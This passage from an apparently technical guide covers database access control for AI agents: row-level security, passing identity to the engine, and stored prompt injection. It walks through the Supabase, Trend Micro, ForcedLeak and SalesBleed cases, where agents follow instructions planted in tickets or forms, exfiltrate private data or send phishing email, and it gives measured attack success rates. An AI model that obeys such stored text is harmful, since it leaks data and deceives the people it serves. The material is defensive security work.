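These guarantees assume that the database engine applies its rules correctly and that the rules are consistent with each other. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2015), in *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, found that these assumptions were often false. They tried five attacks, using only standard features, on six database systems: IBM DB2, Oracle Database, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Firebird. Every system was vulnerable to at least two of the attacks.

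| What went wrong | What the attacker had to be able to do, besides reading | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the attacker attached to a table ran later with a more powerful user's rights | create triggers | PostgreSQL, SQL Server, Firebird |
| The attacker shared a table through a view without having the right to share it | create views | PostgreSQL |
| Access through a view returned after its owner had lost the right to share it | create and share views | DB2, PostgreSQL, MySQL, Firebird |
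| An error message revealed whether a hidden table contained a certain value | insert rows | all six |
| The effects of a trigger revealed whether a hidden table contained a certain value | insert and delete rows | all six |

A trigger is code that the engine runs automatically when a table changes. In some of the other cases, the attack failed only because the system lacked the feature involved.

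The two attacks that worked everywhere show that permission to write to a table can also reveal data in it. Suppose the shop lets its agent register new customers but not read the `customers` table, and every login name must be unique. If the agent tries to add a login name that already exists, the engine returns an error, and the agent learns that the name is in the table.

None of the five attacks works for a role that can only read certain tables. Guarnieri and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that attackers only send SELECT queries, because real users can do much more. A read-only role makes that assumption true for an agent. The shop should therefore recognise that INSERT and the right to create views or triggers each give an attacker new ways around the other rules, as well as permission to change some data.

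The researchers tested versions that are now more than ten years old, including PostgreSQL 9.3.5 (the current version is 18), so their results don't show which of these weaknesses remain.

### What has been proved?

Guarnieri and colleagues argue that vendors had no precise definition of security to aim for, because the SQL standard doesn't provide one. They supplied two definitions. A database has integrity if the access policy authorises every change that succeeds, and confidentiality if users can't infer anything the policy hides from them.

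To make the second definition exact, they compare different possible histories of the database. Write h ≅ᵤ h′ if two histories look the same to user u, meaning that u performs the same actions with the same results and the policy discloses the same data. Let φ be a statement about the data, such as "Ana is in the table of debtors". Confidentiality then requires, for all such histories:

```
if h ≅ᵤ h′ and u can infer φ from h, then φ is also true in h′
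```

If φ were false in h′, the user would have learned which of the two histories had happened, even though the policy was supposed to make them look alike.

The researchers designed a mechanism that checks every command before it runs, and proved that it satisfies both definitions. The proof covers attackers who query, insert and delete data, grant and revoke rights, and create views and triggers. It holds even if they know the access policy and all trigger definitions. A prototype built on PostgreSQL stopped all five attacks. In two test cases, it reached its decision in under a second with up to 100,000 rows in the database.

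No algorithm can decide exactly which commands are safe under these definitions, so the mechanism has to reject some harmless ones. The proof covers only part of SQL. It represents queries in a logic without sums or averages, so it doesn't cover even the shop's best-customer query. It also assumes that users don't work together, and it applies to a mathematical model of a database, not to the code of PostgreSQL or the prototype.

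The rule Perm(q) ⊆ Π(r) therefore has a clear meaning, but Guarnieri and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that any of the six commercial and open-source engines always obeys it. Confidence in those engines comes from long use, testing and fixes for known flaws. The shop still has more reason to trust them than a prompt rule, because a flaw in the engine is a mistake that its developers can find and fix, whereas a model that follows instructions in a hostile review may be working as its design allows.

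## How can one agent serve many users without mixing their data?

Suppose the shop opens its assistant to customers, and Ana and Ben each ask how much they have spent. Table and column privileges don't distinguish between rows, so a role that can read Ana's orders can read Ben's too.

Many agents connect through a service account, a single database identity shared by all users, so the database engine receives the same role name for every user. The rule that customers see only their own orders may then exist only in the application's code, for instance in the query for the order history page, and an agent that writes its own SQL bypasses that code.

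Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026) describes a web application built with Rails whose AI assistant could return peer review scores even though its SQL access was read-only. The developers applied the application's permissions to the assistant's database access and kept its ability to answer open-ended questions.

The alternative is to put the rule in the database. Wang, Yu and colleagues note that a database rule is hard to bypass and applies consistently to every application that uses the data.

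### Views and query modification

One way to limit a user to certain rows is a view. In 1974, Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger (1974), in *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System*, proposed that views could also carry the rules about who may access what. The shop could define a view that contains only Ana's orders:

```
CREATE VIEW anas_orders AS
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana';
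```

A single view called `my_orders` can show different rows to different people if its definition compares `customer` with the name of the connected user. If the definition contained a fixed name instead, the shop would need a separate view for each customer. The shop then grants access to the view but not to the `orders` table, so the agent has to query the view.

Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, let users write queries for the ordinary tables and had the system change each query before running it. They were building this into INGRES, a database system at Berkeley. An administrator stored a set of rules for each user, each with a list of columns and a condition on the rows. In slightly simplified form, the system then did the following for every table reference in a query:

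1. It listed the columns that the query used, including those in its conditions.
2. It found the user's rules that covered all these columns.
3. It joined the conditions of those rules with OR and added the result to the query with AND.

If Q is the query's own condition and Q₁ to Qⱼ are the conditions of the rules, the new condition is:

```
Q AND (Q₁ OR Q₂ OR … OR Qⱼ)
```

In one example, an employee named Smith, who may see only his own record, asks for Jones's salary. The system changes the query's condition to "the name is Jones and the name is Smith". No row satisfies it, so Smith gets an empty result.

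After this change, the system can run the query without further access checks. Stonebraker and Wong expected the added condition to create negligible overhead in most cases, because it can help the system find the rows faster. But the method sometimes returned less data than the user was allowed to see. In another example, Jones is allowed to see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers, and asks for those employees. The query refers to the employee table twice, once for the employees and once for their managers. The system restricts both references, so Jones gets only the employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers.

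Pedro and colleagues tested the same idea on their bookstore chatbot by rewriting its queries. But their program worked outside the database engine, so, like the query checkers described earlier, it had to interpret each query exactly as the engine would.

### How row-level security works

Row-level security makes the rule part of the engine. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how to set it up. For now, assume that each customer connects under a database role with their own name. The shop needs two commands:

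```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
    USING (customer = current_user);
```

The first command hides every row from ordinary roles until a policy allows access. The second adds a policy, an expression that the engine evaluates for each row. If the expression is true, the user may see the row. If the shop forgets the second command, customers see no orders. Ana's role also needs the ordinary privilege to read the table.

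Suppose the agent runs the best-customer query in Ana's session. The engine treats it as if it contained another condition:

```
SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'Ana'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The result is "Ana, 150". If the agent asks for Ben's orders in the same session, it gets no rows.

PostgreSQL checks the policy before it evaluates conditions and functions from the user's query, except functions marked as guaranteed not to leak information. Otherwise, a function in the query could copy Ben's rows somewhere before the engine removed them from the result.

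Policies can also restrict changes. If Ana's role had the right to update orders, the policy above would stop her from changing Ben's order or assigning one of her own to him. If she tried to change Ben's order, the engine would report that zero rows changed, because the row is invisible to her. If she tried to assign one of her orders to him, it would return an error.

A table can have several policies. By default, PostgreSQL combines them with OR, so each new policy can only make more rows accessible. An administrator can also mark a policy as restrictive, and rows must then satisfy it as well. In the manual's example, a restrictive policy hides a table of passwords from an administrator who connects over a network.

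To state the guarantee exactly, let D be the contents of the table, Vₐ(D) the rows that the policy shows to user a, and q any query that only reads this table. Then:

```
result for a = q(Vₐ(D))

if Vₐ(D) = Vₐ(D′), then q(Vₐ(D)) = q(Vₐ(D′))
```

The second line compares two versions of the table that differ only in Ben's and Chloe's orders. Ana's session gets the same result from both, so no query the model writes there can reveal those orders through its result, whatever text the model has read.

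### A correct query with a misleading answer

Ana asks for the average order. The model writes a reasonable query:

```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders;
```

The engine returns 75, the average of Ana's two orders, while the average for the whole shop is 100. 75 is a plausible number, and nothing in the result shows that it covers only Ana's orders. If Ana asked how her orders compare with the average, the agent would find 75 for both and tell her that she is a typical customer.

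An agent can carry such an error into its next query. If a user asked whether the shop's best customer is happy, the agent would find "Ana, 150" and then look up Ana's reviews instead of Chloe's.

Stonebraker and Wong described this problem in 1974. In their example, a user named Adams may see salaries only in the toy department but asks for the average salary in the company. The modified query returns 12,500, the toy department's average, instead of the company's average of 18,500. They remark that this "is probably not what he wants".

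Stonebraker and Wong therefore let administrators exempt averages over a whole table from the restriction. Adams then gets the correct 18,500. But if he adds a condition that every employee meets, the exemption no longer applies and he gets 12,500. The two queries are equivalent but give different answers, an inconsistency they accepted in exchange for flexibility. They ruled out broader exemptions because a persistent user could work out one person's salary from several averages.

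### Should the database filter or refuse?

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, compared two models for restricting users to individual rows. Byun (2004) summarises them in *Access Control by Query Modification*. Under the Truman model, the database silently limits each query to what the user may see. Under the non-Truman model, it either runs the query unchanged or rejects it and tells the user.

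A query is valid under the second model if the permitted data are enough to answer it correctly. More exactly, there must be another query q′ that uses only the permitted views and always gives the same result:

```
q is valid for a   if, for some q′,   q′(Vₐ(D)) = q(D)   for every D
```

Here Vₐ(D) stands for all the views that a may use. Ana's own average is valid because the orders she can see determine it. They don't determine the average over all orders, so that query is invalid and the database rejects it. If the shop gives customers a view that contains the overall average, the query becomes valid and returns the true figure, 100.

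Rizvi and colleagues also allow a query's validity to depend on the data. In Byun's example, students may see the average grade for any course with more than ten students, so whether a student may ask for the average in course 101 depends on how many people are taking it.

The hard part is testing whether a query is valid. Zhang and Mendelzon, in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, gave an algorithm for a query comparison that this test needs. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always give the same result, so a practical system has to reject some valid queries.

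For an agent, rejecting the query is better. An analyst who writes SQL may know about the policy and recognise that 75 is only a partial average. Ana sees only the agent's sentence, and the model has no sign that rows are missing. If the query were rejected, the model would receive an error message and could then run a narrower query or tell Ana that it can't see other customers' orders.

However, PostgreSQL's row-level security filters rows, as does Oracle's equivalent, the Virtual Private Database. PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting can replace filtering with an error, but it exists mainly for backups, where silently omitting rows could be disastrous. It doesn't suit Ana's agent because it also rejects queries for only Ana's orders.

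The shop can also reduce the problem by naming the agent's view `my_orders`, providing a separate view for the overall average, and having the application add a note to each result saying that it covers only the current customer. Like prompt rules, these notes work only if the model follows them. If it ignores one, the answer is misleading, but Ben's orders remain hidden.

### How does the engine learn who is asking?

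So far, each customer has had their own role. With a service account, `current_user` is `shop_agent` for everyone, and the policy would hide all orders because no customer has that name. The application must therefore pass the logged-in customer's identity to the engine in a way that the model's SQL can't change. Otherwise, a hostile review could make the agent act as a different customer.

The most direct method is to open a separate connection for each user under that user's role, so that the database engine authenticates the user. On Ana's connection, the model's SQL can't switch to Ben's role unless her role is a member of his. But a shop with 100,000 customers would need 100,000 roles, and it could no longer share a few open connections among all visitors, as web applications usually do. Sharing connections under a role that is allowed to switch to any customer's role would remove the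 protection, because the model's SQL would run on the same connection and could switch roles too.

A common alternative uses a session variable, a named value that the engine stores for the connection. *Postgres row level security in practice*, a tutorial, includes this pattern. The application keeps its service account and sets the customer's name at the start of each transaction:

```
SET LOCAL app.customer = 'Ana';
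```

The policy then compares each order with this value:

```
USING (customer = current_setting('app.customer'))
```

The word LOCAL makes the value expire when the transaction ends, so it doesn't carry over to the next customer who uses the connection.

This works well when programmers write all the queries. But PostgreSQL lets any role change a variable of this kind, so an agent that can run arbitrary SQL may change it, and the engine would then enforce the policy for the wrong customer. Allowing only SELECT statements doesn't fully prevent this, because a SELECT can call a function that changes settings.

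Oracle's database protects the value by letting a developer link a set of session values, called an application context, to the package of stored code that sets them, as Byun explains. In the example, a trigger runs the package at login, and the package looks up the customer number of the user who logged in to the database rather than accepting a customer's name as input. If the model's SQL called the package again, the package would only set the same number. The example assumes that each customer logs in to the database, so a service account needs some other proof of identity.

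A signed token can identify the user to the database in a form that the model can't forge. When Ana logs in to the shop, the login service issues a short text with her name, an expiry time and a cryptographic signature. The application puts this token in the session variable, and the policy calls a function that checks the signature and expiry time before using the name. The model's SQL can still overwrite the variable, but it can't sign a token for another user, Ben. It could misuse one of Ben's tokens if it found one, for example in a table of logs, so tokens should have a short lifetime to limit this risk. The database itself must verify the token. If the application verifies it and then stores only the name, the model's SQL can replace Ana's name with Ben's.

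| Method | Can the model's SQL change the identity? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate connection for each user | only if the user's role may switch to another | a role for every user, and no shared connections |
| Plain session variable | yes, unless the developer blocks every way to set it | little |
| Signed token, verified by the policy | only with another valid token | verification code and a signing key to protect |

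### When row policies don't apply

In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass row policies. A table's owner normally bypasses them too, but can choose to be subject to them with a separate command.

An agent can easily end up with a role that bypasses row policies. The sample code that Pedro and colleagues show for their job board connects as `postgres`, the usual name of the superuser that PostgreSQL creates at installation. If the job board had used row policies, they would have had no effect on its chatbot. A demonstration on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases, also relied on such a role and is described in the next section.

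Views can cause the same problem, because they normally use their owner's rights. If the owner of `orders` creates a view of monthly sales for each customer, Ana may see Ben's sales in it even though the policy hides his orders. Since version 15, developers have been able to make a view use the rights of the person who queries it.

Some operations also ignore the policies, including TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table. Checks for unique values and for links between tables always cover hidden rows, so an error message may reveal that a hidden row exists.

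A policy that looks up a user's rights in another table can check outdated rights. In the manual's example, an administrator, Alice, lowers Mallory's security level and writes a new secret into a row that Mallory could previously read, both in one transaction. Mallory has meanwhile started a query that locks the same row, so it waits for Alice's transaction to finish. The query then fetches the new secret but checks the policy against Mallory's old security level, so she can read it. A read-only agent can't run such a query, because locking a row in PostgreSQL requires the right to update it. The shop's policy also avoids the problem because it only compares a value in the row with the user's name.

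### Flaws in the engine

Row-level security depends on database code that has had bugs. PostgreSQL may reuse a query's plan to save time when the query runs again. *CVE-2024-10976* (2024) describes how a query planned under one role and then executed under another could apply the wrong policy, so the user might read or change forbidden rows. This could happen when an application shared a connection and switched roles between users. Fixes for two similar, earlier flaws, from 2016 and 2023, had missed some cases.

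PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which a query could keep using an old policy after an administrator changed a role's memberships or attributes. If the shop removed an employee from the managers' group, a connection that was already open might still show that person the managers' rows. PostgreSQL released the fix in August 2026. Version 18 received it in 18.6, because PostgreSQL (2026) withheld 18.5 after finding a new fault in it.

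Another series of flaws involves the statistics that the engine keeps to plan queries efficiently, which include samples of the data in each column and lists of the most common values. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) explains that a user could read some of these samples by defining a suitable operator, even though a view or a row policy should have hidden them. This flaw, too, was a gap left by earlier fixes, from 2017 and 2019.

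A November 2026 PostgreSQL release fixed 52 vulnerabilities (PostgreSQL, 2026). Four of them weakened row policies or views, and two of those four involved INSERT commands with an ON CONFLICT clause, which decides what happens when a new row clashes with an existing one. In 2017, a different flaw in the same kind of command bypassed row policies, according to NVD's *CVE-2017-15099*. A read-only role can't use INSERT, so it would have blocked attacks that used these three flaws.

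PostgreSQL rates the severity of those four flaws and the August one between 4.2 and 5.4 out of 10, but it rates many others fixed in the November release much higher. More than 20 of them could let a user with low privileges run arbitrary code in the database server, and such code can read the data regardless of any policy. Some of these flaws involve functions in added programming languages, which a read-only agent may have no right to create. But the agent's role has low privileges, and untrusted text can influence what the agent sends to the database. The shop therefore has a strong reason to install updates promptly. If it still uses version 14, it needs to upgrade, because the November release was that version's last.

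### Policies that allow everything

The database engine can also enforce a policy that is wrong. This has become a concern with services that generate whole applications, including their databases, from a plain-language description.

Naryzhnykh takes over applications built with three such services, Lovable, Bolt and v0, and checks their database policies. *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security* (Naryzhnykh, 2026) demonstrates the problems on a small task tracker. The tracker's policies are handwritten imitations of what Lovable and Bolt generate, so the example shows the mistakes but not how common they are.

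The task tracker has row-level security switched on for all its tables, but several policies have the condition `true`, including the one that controls who may read the users' profiles. This condition holds for every row, so the policy hides no profiles, whereas the engine would have hidden all of them if there were no policy. A quick check that row-level security is on would not reveal this.

Another policy lets any logged-in user add any row to the table of project members. If a different policy shows a project's tasks only to its members, it gives little protection, because users can add themselves to any project. Someone who reviewed only the task policy might not notice the problem.

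An official vulnerability record from 2025 describes insufficient row policies in sites that Lovable generated up to 15 April of that year, which let people read or change database tables without logging in. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

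## What happens when the malicious text is already stored in the database?

Privileges and row policies control which rows a session may read, but not what an agent does after reading them. Suppose the shop gives its manager an assistant that can read orders, reviews and salaries, because the manager may read all three. The permissions are correct, but strangers write the reviews, and the assistant reads them during the manager's session.

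### From a public form to a trusted session

An attack through stored text has four steps.

1. An outsider submits text through a form that is open to them, such as a product review or a support request. The database stores it as an ordinary row.
2. Later, perhaps weeks later, a trusted user asks the agent an ordinary question.
3. The agent's query returns the outsider's row, and the application adds it to the prompt.
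4. The model follows an instruction in the row. Its next query or tool call runs with the trusted user's rights.

Let w be the stored text, P the operator's instructions with the manager's question, and r the role of the manager's session:

```
q₁ = M(P)
R₁ = execute(q₁)              R₁ contains w
q₂ = M(P + q₁ + R₁)
the engine executes q₂ only if Perm(q₂) ⊆ Π(r)
```

The last line compares the second query with the manager's rights. It doesn't include the rights of the person who wrote w, although w may have determined the query's content.

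Second-order SQL injection also works through safely stored text, but the programmer can repair the faulty program by binding that text as a value. An agent's developer has no such repair:

```
repaired program:   execute(parse(T), w)
agent:              M(P + w)
```

Even if the shop uses prepared statements to store and fetch a review, the review still ends up in the same text as the manager's question. Escaping doesn't help either, because an instruction in ordinary words contains no special characters to escape.

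The attack is less certain to work on an agent than on a faulty program, because the agent has to retrieve the row containing the malicious text and the model then has to follow the instructions in it. An attacker can easily get the row retrieved by using a support ticket, since someone has to read every new ticket.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated such an attack on a support system hosted by Supabase. A developer had connected the database to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through Supabase's MCP connector. Pomerium, a company that sells access control software, lists three roles:

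| Who | Role | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A customer using the public form | `anon` | create their own ticket and messages |
| A support worker | a limited support role | read and answer tickets, but not read sensitive tables |
| The developer's agent | `service_role` | run any SQL on any table, exempt from row policies |

The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for an agent. When the developer asked to see the latest open ticket, the agent read the instructions and followed them. It queried private data that neither the customer nor the support worker could have read.

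The agent then wrote the data into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker could read it as an ordinary customer.

The row policies restricted the customer correctly but had no effect on the agent, whose role was exempt from them. In the earlier notation, the engine computed q(D) for the agent instead of q(Vₐ(D)). As Pomerium points out, the attack violated no database permissions.

If the agent had connected under the support role, the database would have rejected the query for private data. The agent could still have copied other customers' tickets into the attacker's thread, because support workers may read and answer all tickets.

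### How did Supabase respond?

Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), which said that no customer had reported a data leak through the connector. The post denied that the connector bypasses row-level security but acknowledged that it may run with higher privileges. In the demonstration, the connector used a role exempt from the row-level security policies, so they protected nothing even though the engine enforced them.

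Supabase had added warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It had also tried using language models to detect dangerous content. According to bilharmer, these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

The post's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a running application. It recommends a test database or anonymised records instead. For those who control the whole system, it also suggests CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the actions.

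An agent can't leak real records it can't reach, so this advice works whatever the model does. But it doesn't suit the shop, which wants answers about its real orders. bilharmer also concedes that many people who build applications with AI have no separate test database and develop on the live one.

The developer of Tansive, an open-source agent system, responded to the attack with rules about what an agent may do when working for a support engineer, an application developer or an operations engineer. An input filter would have addressed only this attack.

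Since the reply, Supabase has started hosting the connector itself. Its documentation still advises developers to keep the connector away from production data and not to give it to their customers, because it acts with the developer's permissions. The connector still adds warnings to query results, but Supabase describes them as "not foolproof" and recommends that developers review each tool call before approving it.

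The connector also has a read-only mode, which runs all queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user and disables other tools that make changes. Another setting limits the agent to one project. According to the connector's code repository, Supabase recommends both settings and fills them in when developers copy the connection address from its website. Without these settings, the agent can make changes and reach every project in the account.

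Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket. It doesn't prevent a model from following stored instructions or revealing data in other ways, and bilharmer still considers prompt injection the main risk in this mode. For an application's own users, Supabase offers a separate connector that works through the application's API. When the connector was still a plan, bilharmer described it as a way to use existing permissions and row policies.

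### Harm without a forbidden query

Stored text can also cause harm when the agent runs only the query the user wanted. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes such a case for the security company Trend Micro, which built a test agent called Pandora and connected it to a sample database.

A customer service worker asks for a customer's purchase record. The model writes a suitable query, and the engine returns the correct record for a model to summarise. However, the record includes text from a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery notes, and this text contains malicious instructions. The model follows them instead of summarising the record. It writes an email that looks like a security notice from the company's IT department, with a link to a malicious site, and the service sends it to staff.

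Database permissions can't prevent this, because the worker needs the purchase record and the database engine doesn't control the email tool. Even a system that runs only one query per question is at risk, because the stored text can influence how the summarising model uses any other tools it has.

Park also describes an attack on a vector store, an index that finds records by similarity of meaning. In this design, the index keeps a copy of each record's title and content. If an attacker adds a record whose title resembles a common search, the system may retrieve the hostile content for many users. An operator who deletes the original record would also have to remove the copy from the index.

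Park recommends cleaning the input, detecting the intent behind requests and strictly controlling access. In the email case, the most useful control would be on the email tool. For example, the application could allow only fixed templates or show the worker each message before sending it.

### How often do agents follow stored text?

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six data analysis systems, including commercial services from Databricks and Google. In one test, they put SQL into fields that an outsider might be able to edit, such as table cells and column comments, to see whether the agent would include it in its own queries. In another, they put false facts or rules into descriptions and notes to make the agent report a wrong figure.

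Each test had 25 attempts per system, with five kinds of text for each of five databases. The researchers also ran the open-source agent DB-GPT with four models.

| System | Planted SQL had an unauthorised effect | Planted facts produced the attacker's figure |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 16% |
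| Google BigQuery | 24% | 8% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 24% |

An unauthorised effect could be as small as one wrong response. An attack using planted facts counted as successful if the agent's figure was within 10% of the attacker's target. With only 25 attempts, the difference between 24% and 48% is six attempts, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models.

In the experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, GPT-5.2 resisted a hostile review in all ten trials, but here it failed in 12 of 25. The two studies used different attacks and applications, so a model's good result in one application is weak evidence that it will resist attacks in another.

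Databricks Genie blocked all the planted SQL. It often cited a policy when it refused a hijacking attempt, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such policies in the prompt throughout a session. But Genie gave the attacker's figure in six of the 25 tests with planted facts. Repeating a planted fact requires no forbidden action, so the model has less reason to refuse.

The planted facts often failed because the agents never read the fields that contained them. The researchers also did not adjust any of the attack texts after seeing the results, so an attacker who can try again might do better.

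In another test, the stored text falsely claimed that the user had wider access rights. This never worked on the two commercial services or on DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked in 16% of attempts with GPT-5.2 and 24% with DeepSeek V3.2. Such a claim does not change the rights of a database role.

### Which outcomes can permissions prevent?

Whether database permissions help depends on what the stored text leads the agent to do:

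| What the agent does | Can database permissions prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Changes or deletes records | yes, if the role can only read |
| Reads a table that it doesn't need | yes, if the role has no right to read the table |
| Reads another customer's rows | yes, if row policies hide them and apply to the role |
| Gives a false answer | no |
| Sends a harmful message through another tool | no |
| Reveals data that the role may read | no |

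In the shop, a hostile review might lead the assistant to report that customers are delighted with a faulty kettle. The engine runs the right query and returns every complaint, but the error arises when the model writes its answer.

Permissions can at least reduce the damage from the last outcome in the table, by narrowing what the role may read.

### Can a second model screen the results?

Because permissions leave these gaps, a developer may want to remove hostile text before the agent reads it. In tests by Pedro and colleagues, a second model that screened query results stopped both attacks that used stored text. An attacker then has to deceive two models, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that such filters are heuristic and can't guarantee to stop every attack.

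Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a filter misses each hostile review with probability 0.05, and an attacker submits k reviews with different wording. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one review gets through is:

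```
1 − 0.95ᵏ
```

For 20 reviews, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The model might still ignore any that get through, and the mistakes may not be independent. But a public form lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort.

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless text. A customer who writes "please ignore my last message and send the parcel to my office" is giving an instruction, and the support staff need to see it. The filter has to distinguish instructions meant for the staff from those meant for the agent.

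Summers and colleagues treat prompt injection as a data flow problem and propose a database rule that keeps unsanitised data out of the prompt. The database engine can enforce this rule exactly, but someone still has to decide when a review counts as sanitised.

The other common check is human approval of each tool call. bilharmer recommends it but warns that users get tired of approving calls, and that part of a call may be off screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider tired or overloaded reviewers a safety risk. The shop's manager, who can't write SQL, may also fail to recognise a harmful query.

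### The lethal trifecta

Willison proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to recognise hostile text. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker.

A developer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of them. For instance, if the shop's assistant reads orders and reviews, it must have no way to send anything out of the company.

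In the Supabase demonstration, a single database connection provided all three, because the agent read the instructions from the ticket thread and wrote the data back to it. A read-only role would have blocked that write, so database permissions can help an agent pass the test.

Willison thinks the exit is generally the easiest of the three to remove, but an agent may have many exits. Any tool that requests a web page or loads an image can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. Two cases at Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer and sales records, show how easily a developer can miss one.

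In July 2025 the security company Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could place instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and the agent could later follow them and send customer data to the attacker. Salesforce blocked such transfers by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

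In September 2026 another company, Zenity Labs, disclosed SalesBleed, an attack through the same kind of form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it got past the trusted-address control by sending data through internet domain name lookups. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything. The demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but the attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

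Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August 2026, before the disclosure, again by closing a route by which data could leave. Poireault reports that Zenity warned of the same risk in any agent that reads outsiders' records, has access to sensitive data and displays links or images. Narrower rights for the query tool would have limited the loss through either route, including the one Salesforce had not yet found.

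An agent can pass the trifecta test and still be dangerous, because the test covers only the theft of data. Park's email attack needs untrusted text and an email tool, but no private data. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete orders if its role allows it, or mislead the manager about the kettle.

### Dropping the agent's rights

The rule that David C takes from Willison and Bista, that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes, covers harmful changes as well as theft. If a₁ to aₙ are the authors of everything the agent has read so far, the engine should execute the next query only if:

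```
Perm(q₂) ⊆ Π(r) ∩ Π(a₁) ∩ … ∩ Π(aₙ)
```

After reading stored text, the agent keeps only the rights shared by the user and everyone who wrote that text. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent would have had no more than the customer's rights after reading the customer's ticket, so its query for private data would have failed.

The application has to apply this rule, rather than the model, because the hostile text may cause the model to ignore it. For example, the application can close the manager's connection and open one under a weaker role as soon as a result contains outside text.

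To do this, the application must know who wrote each value, and an ordinary table doesn't record that. The shop could classify its columns instead. Anyone can write the text in `reviews`, and customers choose the names in `customers`, so under a strict reading of the rule, the assistant would lose most of its rights as soon as it read the best customer's name.

The shop can avoid some of this loss by restricting what reaches the assistant. A number can't contain an instruction, so the best-customer query could return a customer number instead of a name. For the reviews, the shop could use a design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a separate model with no tools reads each outside document and may return only a value of a fixed kind. That model could label each review "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and ordinary code could reject any other output and count the labels. The assistant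 would learn how many of Chloe's reviews are positive without reading any of them. A hostile review could still cause the model to mislabel it, but could not affect the other labels or trigger a query.

For SQL agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model write the query and the code to analyse its results, but never see the rows. Stored text then can't influence the model, but the agent can't judge whether the rows answer the question or use them to choose a second query. These designs suit questions that the shop can answer with numbers or categories, but not a request to explain why Chloe is unhappy.

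Data the agent has already read stays in its prompt after its rights are reduced. If the assistant reads the salaries and then a hostile review, it is left with only the public's rights, but the public may post reviews, so the assistant could post a salary in one. To prevent this, the application would have to remove the salaries from the prompt before fetching any reviews, or give the reviews to a separate agent that has never read the salaries.

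## What can go wrong when every query is permitted?

An agent can do harm using only permitted queries. Suppose the shop lets its agent read the view `average_salary` but not the table `staff_salaries`. The shop has four employees, and the view shows an average of 50,000. A fifth person joins, and the average rises to 52,000. The five now earn 260,000 in total and the first four earn 200,000, so the agent can work out that the new employee earns 60,000.

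Anyone who knows the headcount and sees the average staff salary before and after a new employee joins can work out that employee's salary, if no other salaries change. They multiply each average by the headcount at the time and subtract the first total from the second. The agent can't ask about one person because the view always covers the whole staff, but two permitted answers together still reveal one person's salary. Database researchers call this inference.

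Two other harms can occur even when every query passes its privilege checks. The agent can give a false answer based on data it is allowed to read, or it can run permitted queries until the database has no capacity left for other users.

### Subtracting one total from another

Inference is a much older problem than language models. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton examined how hard it is to protect a database from users who combine the answers to a series of questions.

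An obvious defence is to refuse questions about groups of fewer than k people. If the database covers n people, it must also refuse questions about groups of more than n − k, because subtracting such a group's total from the total for everyone would reveal the total for the few people left out.

In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that this defence almost always fails. Their example is an imaginary university college with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. With k = 2, the database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, since there is only one. But it answers two broader questions:

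```
all five women                                       90,000
the four women who are not CS professors             75,000
difference (Dodd's salary)                           15,000
```

This method needs a suitable pair of questions for each target. Denning and colleagues also found a general version. Let q(X) be the total for everyone who meets condition X, and let C be the condition that identifies the target. Let T be any condition that between 2k and n − 2k people meet, such as being male. Then:

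```
q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)
```

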